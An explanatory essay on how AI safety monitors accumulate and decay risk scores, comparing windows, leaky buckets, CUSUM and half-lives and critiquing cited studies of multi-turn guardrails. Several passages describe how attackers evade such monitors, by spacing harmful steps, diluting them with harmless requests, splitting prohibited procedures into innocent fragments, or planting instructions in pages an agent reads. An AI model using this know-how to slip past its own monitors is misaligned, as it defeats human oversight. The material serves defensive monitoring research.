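# Decaying risk scores in AI safety monitors: temporary elevated-risk states and permanent labels

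## Why a safety monitor remembers, and why its memory should fade

A runtime safety monitor is software that checks messages or actions while an AI system is in use and can warn, restrict or block. Chatbot companies use these monitors to check what people type and what the model writes back. For AI agents, which are language models that can browse the web, run commands or send messages on someone's behalf, the monitor also checks those actions. Models are themselves trained to refuse harmful requests, and the monitor catches some of the cases where that training fails.

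Many monitors judge each message by itself and then discard the result. Others keep a risk score, a running total of past warning signs, and treat a user or an agent more strictly once the total gets high enough. This can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. But if warning signs count forever, ordinary people who use the system a lot end up under suspicion, while an attacker can wait out a warning sign that counts for only a few minutes.

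### Flags, scores and thresholds

A flag is a warning about one message or action, raised by a rule or by a classifier, which is a model trained to sort inputs into categories (here, harmless and harmful). For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files, as detection tools. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation, which can lead to the user losing their account. OpenAI says it keeps people in the process because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant.

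A monitor can flag an agent's session for something the user didn't do. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor for agents built on the OpenClaw software. It runs checks at ten points in an agent's work, including when a message arrives, before the agent uses a tool and before a reply goes out. Some of the checks are for web pages that contain planted instructions to the agent. When such a page triggers a flag, the monitor adds risk points to the session (one conversation or one agent run), even though the user may be the victim.

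A flag's weight is the number of points it adds to the score. The threshold is the score at which the monitor changes how it treats a user or agent, and an elevated state is the temporary period of stricter treatment that follows. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced a similar system for ChatGPT at the end of October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if several chats end that way. Each ended chat works like a flag, "several" is the threshold, and the pause is the elevated state.

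A monitor's memory needs careful design because its flags are unreliable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes monitoring as a stream of imperfect safety signals and a decision rule that uses the signals so far to judge whether the output is safe or unsafe. The signals can come from a separate checking model, which is effective but can take a lot of computation to run beside the main one, or from the internals of the model writing the answer, which takes less. Either source will sometimes flag harmless behaviour, and a risk score adds up these false flags along with the true ones.

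### Harm that no single message shows

Most guardrails act on each message alone and keep no running total, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). That may seem safer given how unreliable flags are, but it misses accumulated risk, which the paper defines exactly. A session contains accumulated risk if the session as a whole breaks a policy, the risk of each turn judged alone stays below the per-turn threshold, and some scoring rule that also reads the earlier turns reaches a session threshold. The last condition limits the definition to harm that a monitor could detect from the session's history.

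Such a session can develop in several ways. A user can split a prohibited procedure into narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer, and then combine the answers. Someone can ask for harmless facts about a person until the facts together identify that person. Or a user can repeatedly reframe a refused request and build on each partial answer.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of a person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether Arizona allowed fireworks, but not how to build a vehicle bomb. Many people ask such questions for ordinary reasons. In the paper's tests, a classifier that read one prompt at a time did only slightly better than guessing at identifying the pieces of a harmful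 task.

Signs of harmful intent may also be spread across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a pattern in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks benign unless the reader knows about the first. A score that resets with every new chat would miss this, so some monitors keep a record for the account as well as for the session.

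Adding up flags helps only if at least some of the separate steps raise a flag, and by Mishra and colleagues' definition, no single step is bad enough to justify a block. It therefore makes sense for a monitor that keeps a score to flag evidence too weak to act on directly, and to base its decision on the total. Li likewise counts slow escalation through repeated low-grade signals among the attacks that a monitor has to handle. But flagging weaker evidence produces more false flags for all users, which makes the rest of the design harder.

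### No memory, fading memory, permanent memory

A monitor can keep no record of past flags, a record that counts for less over time, or a record that always counts in full. All three exist in practice, sometimes within one company.

Some safety monitors keep no memory because the company has promised not to retain customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes an arrangement in which the company does not keep eligible business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Safety systems compatible with this promise have evaluated each interaction separately, and OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without giving its staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews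 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that its rival Anthropic had instead set a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since moved to soften that rule. A risk score can be computed from just a weight and a time for each flag, without a log of conversations, but a human reviewer would then have nothing to read when the score was high.

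Decay makes old flags count for less as time or turns pass. In some systems the score shrinks gradually. If it shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period, the decay is exponential, and the time it takes to halve is its half-life. Other systems give each record a time-to-live (TTL), a fixed period after which the record no longer counts. A recurring job called an expiry sweep finds and removes expired records. Li's monitor uses a TTL and a sweep, and the stated reason is that elevated risk should be temporary.

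How long the memory lasts varies enormously:

- *ClawSentry* (2026), on a monitor for AI agents, uses a window of 300 seconds for recent high-risk events in its benchmark setting. Older events drop out.
- *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) counts abnormal behaviour over ten minutes and sets off a high-risk alert after three attack commands in a row.
- *FinHarness* (2026), on agents that handle financial tasks, measures age in turns of the conversation. One weak signal falls back into the lowest band after a single quiet turn, while signs that the whole session has changed direction persist indefinitely.
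- OpenAI's "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger in a user's ChatGPT conversations, last for what the company calls a limited time.

A permanent label has no expiry and lasts unless someone removes it. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a clear example. Developers can attach a stable identifier to each of their users. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks that identifier from its models, and it says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. OpenAI acts more gradually against whole organisations. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days.

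Serious and well-established violations may well justify a lasting mark. The block on an identifier rests on one finding in which OpenAI has high confidence, but a risk score that never fades lets weak and doubtful findings add up until they count as much as a strong one, even when the person is innocent.

### Sixty days to a false alarm

Suppose each flag adds 1 point and the threshold is 3. An honest heavy user sends 50 messages a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. She gets 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 false flags a day, or one every 20 days. Without decay, her score reaches the threshold after 60 days on average.

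Sixty days is an average, and some users like her will cross the line much sooner. If false flags are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely, their number over a given period follows (very nearly) a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that occur at a steady rate. That gives the chance that she has reached the threshold by a given day:

| Days of use | False flags expected | Chance of having reached 3 points |
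|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 60 | 3 | 58% |
| 120 | 6 | 94% |
| 180 | 9 | 99% |

After a year, the chance that she is still below the threshold is a few in a million. By then the company can learn almost nothing about her from her elevated state, because practically every honest customer with her habits is in the same state. Someone who sends 5 messages a day also reaches the threshold, after 600 days on average. A count without decay ends up measuring how much people use the system and how long they have had an account.

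One false flag in a thousand messages is probably not too pessimistic an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that the company's earlier system for blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that the newer one refuses 0.05%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rates of false refusals are lower. If all of them were mistakes, the user in the example would last about 16 days under the older rate and 120 under the newer. However, a flag that only adds a point can fire on weaker evidence than an outright refusal, and therefore more often. A better classifier would let the user last longer, but only one that made no mistakes would let them last indefinitely.

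Raising the threshold has the same limitation. At 6 points, she reaches it after 120 days on average instead of 60, and every attacker can draw three more flags before reaching it. Dividing flags by messages would stop heavy use from counting against her, because her rate would settle near one flag per thousand messages. But it would also allow dilution, in which an attacker mixes harmful requests with many harmless ones so that the harmful ones stand out less.

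The independence assumption is questionable because false flags probably come in bunches, depending on what a person is working on. A nurse who asks several questions about overdoses might trigger three false flags in an afternoon and then none for months. Decay does little to help her, since her flags arrive as close together as an attacker's would. The example therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of decay, and it best describes false flags that have no common cause.

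The honest user's stray flags are further apart than the flags many attackers raise. Hers arrive about 20 days apart, and only about one in twenty comes within a day of the previous one. Someone who works through a harmful task in one sitting may raise three in an hour. If the score fades over a day or so, the effect of her last flag will usually be gone before the next one arrives, while the attacker's three flags will still add up.

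A score that fades within an hour has the opposite problem. An attacker who raised two flags before noon can return after lunch with a score of zero, and a patient attacker can space out the harmful steps so that the score never reaches the threshold.

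## How separate warning signs are added into one score

Before a risk score can fade, the monitor needs a rule for combining flags into one number. In the example of the honest heavy user, the monitor added one point per flag. Many monitors instead score each turn of a conversation from 0 to 1 by how suspicious it looks, then combine the turn scores. The combining rule determines whether twenty mildly suspicious turns count for more than a single one.

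### Average, maximum, sum and moving average

The simplest rules for combining turn scores are the average, the maximum (the score of the worst turn so far) and the sum. An exponential moving average keeps a fixed share of its old value after each turn and takes the rest from the new turn's score. It stores only one number per session, so it takes few resources to run.

The table compares the four rules on sessions where every suspicious turn scores 0.5 and every other turn scores 0. The moving average starts at 0 and keeps 75% of its old value each turn. For this rule, the table gives the highest value the average reaches.

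| Session | Average | Maximum | Sum | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn, suspicious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 20 turns, 1 suspicious | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 turns, all suspicious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 20 turns, all suspicious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 |

Only the sum keeps rising as suspicious turns accumulate, which is also why it flagged the honest heavy user. The moving average differs between one suspicious turn and four, but it can't exceed 0.5 however long the session lasts.

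Taking the highest score across turns ignores whether a warning sign persists. It also raises the false-alarm rate, because every turn is another chance of a false flag. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per item becomes 40% over ten items and 64% over twenty if the errors are independent. The increase is smaller if errors cluster in the same sessions, but the rate per session never falls below the rate per item.

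### The ceiling on a weighted average

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why a weighted average that favours recent turns fails, though it is probably the first rule most engineers would try. The paper considers a proxy, which is software that sits between an application and a language model and has to allow or block each request almost instantly, without calling another model. The proxy searches the user's messages for phrases typical of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. Each category of phrase has a weight. For example, telling the model that it is now in an unrestricted mode counts as "role confusion" and adds 0.5 to the turn's score.

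Suppose the turns score s₁ to sₙ and have positive weights w₁ to wₙ. Their weighted average is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If every turn has the same score s, then s factors out of the numerator, the two sums of weights cancel, and the result is s, however many turns there are. Corll's version gives the last turn twice the weight of the first, but any other weights would give the same result. When the scores differ, the average lies between the lowest and the highest. It therefore can't flag a session in which no single turn reaches the threshold, and those are the sessions for which a monitor needs a session score.

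Under the weighted average, a conversation with role confusion in all twenty turns scores 0.5, the same as a single-turn conversation with role confusion. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.7. Corll tried the weighted average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn in those five matched a pattern.

Under averaging, clean turns pull the score down, so one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation would score lower than twenty. Corll also writes that the two would score the same, which isn't quite right. The flaw in averaging is worse than that, because adding clean turns to a conversation lowers its score.

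Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of combining scores within single long prompts, rather than across turns. Their probes were small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When harmful requests sat inside very long stretches of ordinary code, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them. The same probe missed under 2% when scored by the highest value of a moving average, but it wrongly flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. One probe that relied on the maximum missed no harmful requests but wrongly flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

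For further work, the team chose a design that averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Some of that improvement may come from other differences between the probes, but the reasoning behind the rule is plausible. Averaging keeps one odd token from setting off an alarm, and taking the maximum keeps harmless text elsewhere from lowering an attack's score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes averaging over a sliding window in training, so that a single spurious token doesn't get a whole exchange flagged.

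### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement for the weighted average starts from the worst turn and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match a pattern) + 0.15 × (number of different categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest score of any single turn. If nothing matches, the category term is zero. The formula adds 0.2 when scores rise over three or more turns in a row, and 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The total can't exceed 1, and the proxy blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7.

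For example, suppose a conversation has four user turns that score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories. The peak score is 0.5. Half the turns match, which adds 0.225, and the second category adds 0.15. The total is 0.875, so the proxy blocks the request. Corll's weighted average would have given the same conversation about 0.23.

The formula also raises the score when one category persists across turns. If four out of four turns show role confusion, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Twenty out of twenty give the same score because the formula uses the share of matching turns, not their number, so it still can't distinguish a long attack from a short one. Harmless turns still lower the score, but no longer below the peak.

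The repetition bonus looks risky for honest users because it equals the blocking threshold. Someone who sends four lightly edited versions of a long prompt in a row would be blocked even if none of them contained a suspicious phrase.

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 benign ones. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 benign conversations, or 1.20%. All 121 came from a set of 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations, so ordinary users would see about one false block in every 83 conversations. The formula flagged them mostly because of role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do.

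Corll reports a precision of 81.5%, which is the share of flagged conversations that were attacks. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and they made up more than 5% of the test set. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 7%.

The persistence factor, 0.45 in the formula, strongly affects recall. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false positives rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition. It happens because two of the categories have a weight of 0.3. A conversation that matches one of them in every turn scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor, so a whole group of test conversations reached the threshold of 0.7 together when the factor reached 0.4. With the factor at 0.45, a conversation that matches one of these categories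 must do so in at least eight of every nine turns to be flagged, and 39 of the 54 missed attacks fell short of that.

The size of the jump is weak evidence about real attackers, because Corll built 579 of the attack conversations by combining sentences from a public collection of single-turn jailbreak prompts according to a few set patterns, such as repeating one category throughout. The other nine were handwritten. Corll had to construct the conversations because there was no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections. The test data also may not have been separate from the data used for tuning. Corll describes them as separate, but the plot of the tuning runs shows the same numbers of conversations as the test and the same results at 0.45.

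Corll treated gradual escalation in innocent language as out of scope. Corll also tested two collections of conversations that contain such attacks or other social engineering, but recall was 0% with both the weighted average and the new formula because the messages contained no telltale phrases. The results above exclude these two collections.

### A moving average above a baseline

A monitor that adds up warning signs will soon flag an agent whose ordinary work looks risky, such as a security analyst's agent that reviews access rights and reads logs all day. *Session Risk Memory (SRM)* (Chitan, 2026) addresses this by comparing each session with its own beginning.

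The module works on top of a gate, a program that checks each action an agent proposes against the agent's assigned role and blocks those that don't fit. The gate gives every action a risk between 0 and 1. Over the first three turns, Session Risk Memory averages these risks to set a baseline. From then on it counts only the excess above the baseline, treating anything below as zero, and updates a moving average:

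new score = 0.75 × old score + 0.25 × excess

The monitor flags the session when the score reaches 0.20, and the flag stays for the rest of the session. An excess of 0.3 in every turn produces scores of 0.075, 0.131, 0.173 and 0.205, so it triggers the flag on the fourth turn. An excess of 0.19 never does, however long it continues, because the score is a moving average. Its weights shrink with age, but like any average it can't exceed its largest input. The low threshold makes this less of a problem, but an agent that stays slightly above its baseline can continue indefinitely without being flagged.

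An attack that starts in the first three turns raises the baseline the module compares later turns with. Chitan accepts this weakness and relies on the gate to handle early attacks.

Chitan tested the system on 80 constructed sessions of six or seven turns, half benign and half attacks such as slowly widening a data query and then uploading the result. The gate alone caught every attack and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign sessions. Chitan reports that with Session Risk Memory, detection stayed at 100% and false positives fell to 0%.

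Five per cent of 40 sessions is two, so the whole improvement is two sessions that changed from flagged to unflagged. Even if the true false-positive rate were 7%, a run of 40 benign sessions with no false positives would happen about one time in twenty. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent benign cases, with no false positives among them, to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The test can show that the mechanism works as intended on the kind of sessions it was built for, but it can't establish a false-positive rate.

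The reported improvement also doesn't fit the described set-up. Chitan writes that the combined system blocks a session if either the gate or the accumulated score triggers a block. Adding a second trigger can't remove false positives or delay detection, yet the results show fewer false positives and slightly later detection, with the average attack caught at turn 4.45 instead of 4.05. The figures presumably describe Session Risk Memory acting without the gate's vetoes. If so, the trade-off is reasonable, but it isn't a result for the combined system.

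### Combining different kinds of evidence

The scores described so far combine similar flags from different turns. Other systems also combine different kinds of judgement about the conversation, so they can catch attacks that contain no telltale phrase.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model to make three judgements. One rates the current request from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation's history and decides whether it is heading somewhere harmful. The last checks whether the model's previous reply may have helped an attacker. The combined score is

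F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where R is the rating of the current request and H combines the other two judgements. The bracket reduces the influence of the history as the current request gets worse. History counts in full when R is 1, by half when R is 3, and not at all when R is 5, since such a request is bad enough alone. The system adds a further penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns. Up to 2.0 the model answers normally, up to 3.5 it answers under safety constraints, and above that it refuses. After one refusal it refuses everything else in the conversation.

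Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models against two automated attack methods that plan over several turns. The attacks succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time without a defence, and between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time with THRD. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 2.8 percentage points on each model, to 12.4% and 18.8%. The extra checks took 15 to 22 seconds per turn, which would be hard to accept in an ordinary chatbot.

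Each judgement contributed a lot. In one set of tests, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 25% without the rating of the current request, to 26% without the reading of the history, and to 17% without the check on replies. The formula mattered far less. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions, including a plain weighted sum and a maximum, and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time with all of them. However, they compared the formulas only against the easier of the two attack methods, which simpler defences that judged each turn alone had also largely stopped. The choice of formula might matter more against the harder method.

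The permanent refusal also helped. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attackers succeeded after a refusal. Its effect on honest users is unknown, since the test of harmless requests used single prompts, with no later turns to refuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for general use.

The hand-made formula in Mishra and colleagues' Conversational Risk Accumulation framework was much less successful. It combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the model has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether the model is refusing less often than before. The default weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the session's score is the highest value reached during the session.

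The researchers built a benchmark of 1,200 sessions that pairs each harmful session with a harmless one on the same topic with the same number of turns. On the 240 sessions they kept for testing, a randomly chosen harmful session had a higher combined score than a randomly chosen harmless one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, the score also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

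Performance varied widely around the average. The score was almost perfect on prohibited instructions split into fragments and on users who wore down the model's refusals. But on attempts to collect facts about a person, it usually ranked harmless sessions above harmful ones. The harmless sessions were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the name-detection software found more names in them than in the harmful sessions, which had fictional targets. A fixed weight on detected names could not correct for this.

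A small neural network that learned to combine the signals raised the ranking score from 60% to 99%. The score fell to 83% when the researchers had another model paraphrase the text, so part of the gain came from memorising the benchmark's wording. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 92% on both the original and the paraphrased text. But networks often did no better than chance, and sometimes much worse, on types of attack that were missing from their training data.

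The networks also ranked attacks written by people surprisingly well, again with scores of about 92%, but the threshold chosen on the artificial sessions worked poorly. At that threshold, the first network caught only 21% of the human-written attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. Gao found a similar gap in monitors that read an agent's internal activity. One had a ranking score of 92% but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

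Giving the whole transcript to a language model worked better than any of the scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, separated harmful from harmless sessions perfectly on the first version of the benchmark. Qwen3Guard, a much smaller model built for moderation, came close, and had a ranking score of nearly 100% on the human-written attacks. Mishra and colleagues list a false-positive rate for it there that is mathematically incompatible with that score, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Llama Guard 3, another moderation model, fell from nearly 100% on the artificial sessions to 70% on the human-written ones. Reading the whole transcript is slower and more expensive, and Mishra and colleagues recommend their network mainly where a monitor needs an inexpensive score after every turn.

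### When one threshold is enough

A monitor may not need to add up separate warning signs if a model can read the whole conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests a very simple rule. After each step, a separate model called the verifier estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. In effect, the rule uses the maximum risk across all steps. The researchers set the threshold on labelled examples so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

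They compared it with sequential tests, which use the whole series of verifier scores. After each step, the test estimates how many times more probable the series would be in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one, and raises an alarm when that ratio is high enough. In principle, this makes better use of weak evidence that builds up over time.

The single threshold was competitive with the sequential tests. One of the sequential tests caught more harmful outputs than any other rule on multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model, but the single threshold caught the most on single exchanges labelled for harmful content. When the monitor looked for wrong answers in mathematical solutions, the sequential tests caught somewhat more errors but raised their alarms much later. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. Monitors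 caught nearly all harmful outputs with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one on the multi-turn conversations.

This is good evidence against elaborate scoring inside a conversation. It doesn't carry over to scoring a user across several days, because the verifier in the multi-turn test received the entire conversation so far at every turn. Its latest score already took the earlier turns into account, so the monitor didn't need to keep a record of them. THRD reads the history in the same way. Over days, the relevant messages may be spread over dozens of conversations, which take a lot of compute to reread each time and which the company may have promised not to keep. The monitor then has only its stored flags, so the rule for combining them has to account for the earlier behavior that the verifier could read directly.

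The guarantee on false alarms also covers only one conversation at a time. An account can stay open indefinitely, so if the monitor scored each user by their worst conversation on record, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing.

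## How the score fades: windows, steady drains and half-lives

Decay stops old false flags from counting forever, but decay rules differ in the shape of their curves as well as in speed. Two scores can both reach zero after two days and still differ widely after one.

Suppose a user triggers three 1-point flags within a few minutes and none afterwards. The table shows how the resulting score of 3 changes under four decay rules, where t is the number of hours since the flags.

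| Rule | Score after t hours | 12 h | 24 h | 36 h | 48 h | 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 48 hours | 3 if t < 48, otherwise 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady drain of 1.5 points a day | 3 − t/16, but never below 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-life of 24 hours | 3 × 2^(−t/24) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curve with a 48-hour lifetime | 3 × (1 − (t/48)²), then 0 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 |

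This user would stay at or above a threshold of 2 for 48 hours under the window, about 28 under the curve with a set lifetime, 16 under the drain and 14 under the half-life.

### Fixed windows

A fixed window, such as the 300-second one in *ClawSentry*, adds up the weights of all flags younger than a certain age and ignores the rest. A time-to-live (TTL) on each flag has the same effect. Li calls the TTL in OpenClaw PRISM a form of decay, but a flag with only a TTL keeps its full weight until it expires.

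Windows are easy to explain to users and reviewers. Their main drawback is that flags lose all their weight at once when the window ends. In the example, the three flags still count in full after 47 hours, and an hour later they don't count at all.

The score also depends on whether each flag has its own timer. Some systems might keep one timer for the whole record and restart it with every new flag. The honest heavy user from earlier gets a false flag every 20 days on average. With a TTL of 30 days, her score averages 1.5 if each flag expires separately. If every flag restarts a shared timer, about 78% of her flags arrive before it runs out, so all the earlier flags still count and her total can climb for months.

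### Steady drains

Engineers often describe a steady drain as a leaky bucket. Each flag pours in some water, a hole lets it out at a constant rate, and the threshold is a line near the rim. When a new flag arrives, the monitor computes

new score = max(0, old score − drain rate × time since the last update) + weight of the new flag.

The drain acts on the total, so three points take three times as long to disappear as one. Over long periods, the score keeps rising only if flags add points faster than the drain removes them. At 1.5 points a day, the honest heavy user's occasional false flag is gone after 16 hours. Someone who triggers two false flags a day gains a net half point a day and will eventually cross any threshold.

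CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, applies the same idea to scores that arrive at every step. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it is a standard method for noticing that a process has changed. If s is the score of the latest step and k is a constant, then

new total = max(0, old total + s − k).

A step that scores above k raises the total, and a step below k lowers it. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long harmless stretch could offset the high scores from a later attack.

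Corll, who also wrote *Peak + Accumulation*, tests this on agents in *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026). Corll planted malicious instructions in the records of agents' runs, each weak enough to score below the detector's alarm threshold of 0.50, and inserted harmless text into other runs for comparison. The constant k was the median score of harmless events, about 0.43.

When the instructions told the agent to send a code repository to an outside server, CUSUM separated attacks from harmless insertions better than single scores did. Corll compared four attacks with six harmless insertions, and the attack raised the total more in 17 of the 24 possible pairs, while the highest single score in the run did no better than chance. But when the instructions involved other file and download actions, the detector gave attacks and harmless actions about the same score, roughly 0.42. The three attacks that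 Corll could use added nothing to the total, and no other value of k helped.

The positive result comes from only three tasks, so it is weak evidence that CUSUM works in practice. The negative result needs less data because it follows from the arithmetic. If an attack's steps never score above k, subtracting k from each score leaves nothing to add up. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak signal but can't create one. This applies equally to the other decay rules.

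*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM in conversations where a user gradually pushes a model towards a harmful answer. The monitor estimates a risk r for each turn from the model's internal activity and adds up the log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), instead of the risks themselves. Each turn it also subtracts k, which is set to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose that average corresponds to a risk of 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. A turn with a risk of 30% then adds 1.35, and three such turns add 4.05, although each was probably harmless on its own. A single turn with a risk of 0.1% then subtracts 4.7, which returns the total to zero.

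In tests by Yan and colleagues, the full system wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations and caught 88.7% of attacks. Without CUSUM, it wrongly flagged 13.8%, caught 93.8%, and raised the alarm about 0.4 turns earlier. They reasonably credit CUSUM with suppressing false alarms, but a stricter threshold would also have done that while catching fewer attacks. To show that CUSUM itself is better, they would need to compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate.

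Both papers probably set k too low for long sessions. If harmless steps score k on average, the total still tends to climb, because it can rise freely but can't fall below zero. If the deviations from k are independent, the total's typical height grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about twice as high after 400 steps as after 100. The usual remedy is to set k between the typical harmless score and the typical score under attack. Yan and colleagues' main set of conversations averaged about five turns, too few for this drift to show. Corll saw a related problem with k = 0.25, where the total mostly measured the length of the agent's task.

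### Half-lives, and what the monitor has to store

Under exponential decay with a half-life h, the update is

new score = old score × 2^(−time since the last update / h) + weight of the new flag.

Internet routers used this rule in the 1990s. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a way to handle network routes that keep disappearing and coming back. Each disappearance adds a point to the route's score, the score decays with a half-life, and the router stops using the route while the score is too high. The method is meant to make recent disappearances count more than old ones, and repeated disappearances count more than a single one.

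They also chose exponential decay because it takes little compute. Decaying a score for a time a and then for a time b gives the same result as decaying it once for a + b, since 2^(−a/h) × 2^(−b/h) = 2^(−(a+b)/h), where h is the half-life. The router can therefore decay a score over a gap of any length with one multiplication.

With a half-life, a safety monitor needs to store only the last score and its time. Suppose a user raises flags at hours 0, 24 and 48, each adding 1 point, and the half-life is 24 hours. A monitor that kept all three times could compute the score at hour 72 as 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.875. If it kept only the running score and its time, the score would be 1 after the first flag, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, then halve to 0.875 by hour 72. The two methods always agree because every flag shrinks by the same factor over the same gap, whatever its age.

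With a window, the monitor needs the time of every flag still inside it, because the current total isn't enough to work out later scores. Suppose two users both have 2 points at hour 40 under a 48-hour window. One raised flags at hours 1 and 2, the other at hours 1 and 39. At hour 60 the first has no points and the second has 1.

The leaky bucket also needs only the last score and its time, because it drains the total regardless of how old each flag is. If each flag has to fade according to its own age, exponential decay is the only rule that lets the monitor discard the individual flags.

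How much storage this saves depends on what the monitor scores. Our heavy user collects about 18 false flags a year, and 18 timestamps are easy to store. An agent that gets a score for every action may produce thousands of scores a day. But if the company discards the flags, it can't recalculate past scores when it changes the half-life.

Under exponential decay, flags that arrive at a steady rate push the score towards a ceiling. If each flag adds 1 point, the score just after a flag approaches

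1 / (1 − 2^(−gap between flags / h)).

In an example from Villamizar and colleagues with four events per half-life, the score runs 1, 1.84, 2.55, 3.14, 3.64 and so on, levelling off at about 6.3. With two events per half-life the ceiling is about 3.4, and with one it is 2. With a half-life of 24 hours, the score of the user with two false flags a day, who would eventually overflow the leaky bucket, levels off at about 3.4. An attacker who kept to the same pace would never reach a threshold above that ceiling. A longer half-life would raise the attacker's ceiling, but it would raise the ceiling for honest users too. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which compares half-lives from 1 to 24 hours, false alarms rose steeply as the half-life increased.

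An exponential score never reaches zero. After ten half-lives, 3 points have become 0.003, which is harmless but still has to be stored. Villamizar and colleagues therefore set a maximum time for which the router keeps a record of past trouble.

A TTL can do the same job, but it interacts with the half-life. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), a paper on web-application security, kept the TTL fixed and varied the decay rate. A slow rate, which removed only 14% of a record's weight before it expired, gave the same F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) as no decay. A rate ten times faster removed 78% and lowered the F1 score from 60.4% to 56.6%. It also raised the false-positive rate, apparently because the records were evidence that access was legitimate. In a risk score, where records count against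 the user, faster decay should reduce false positives. In both cases, a half-life much longer than the TTL has little effect, and the rule behaves like a fixed window.

### A curve with a set lifetime

Security teams face a similar problem with shared lists of known threats. MISP is an open-source platform on which organisations exchange signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that spreads malware or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. File fingerprints stay useful for much longer than addresses, which go stale quickly because attackers abandon them and an internet provider may then give them to innocent customers.

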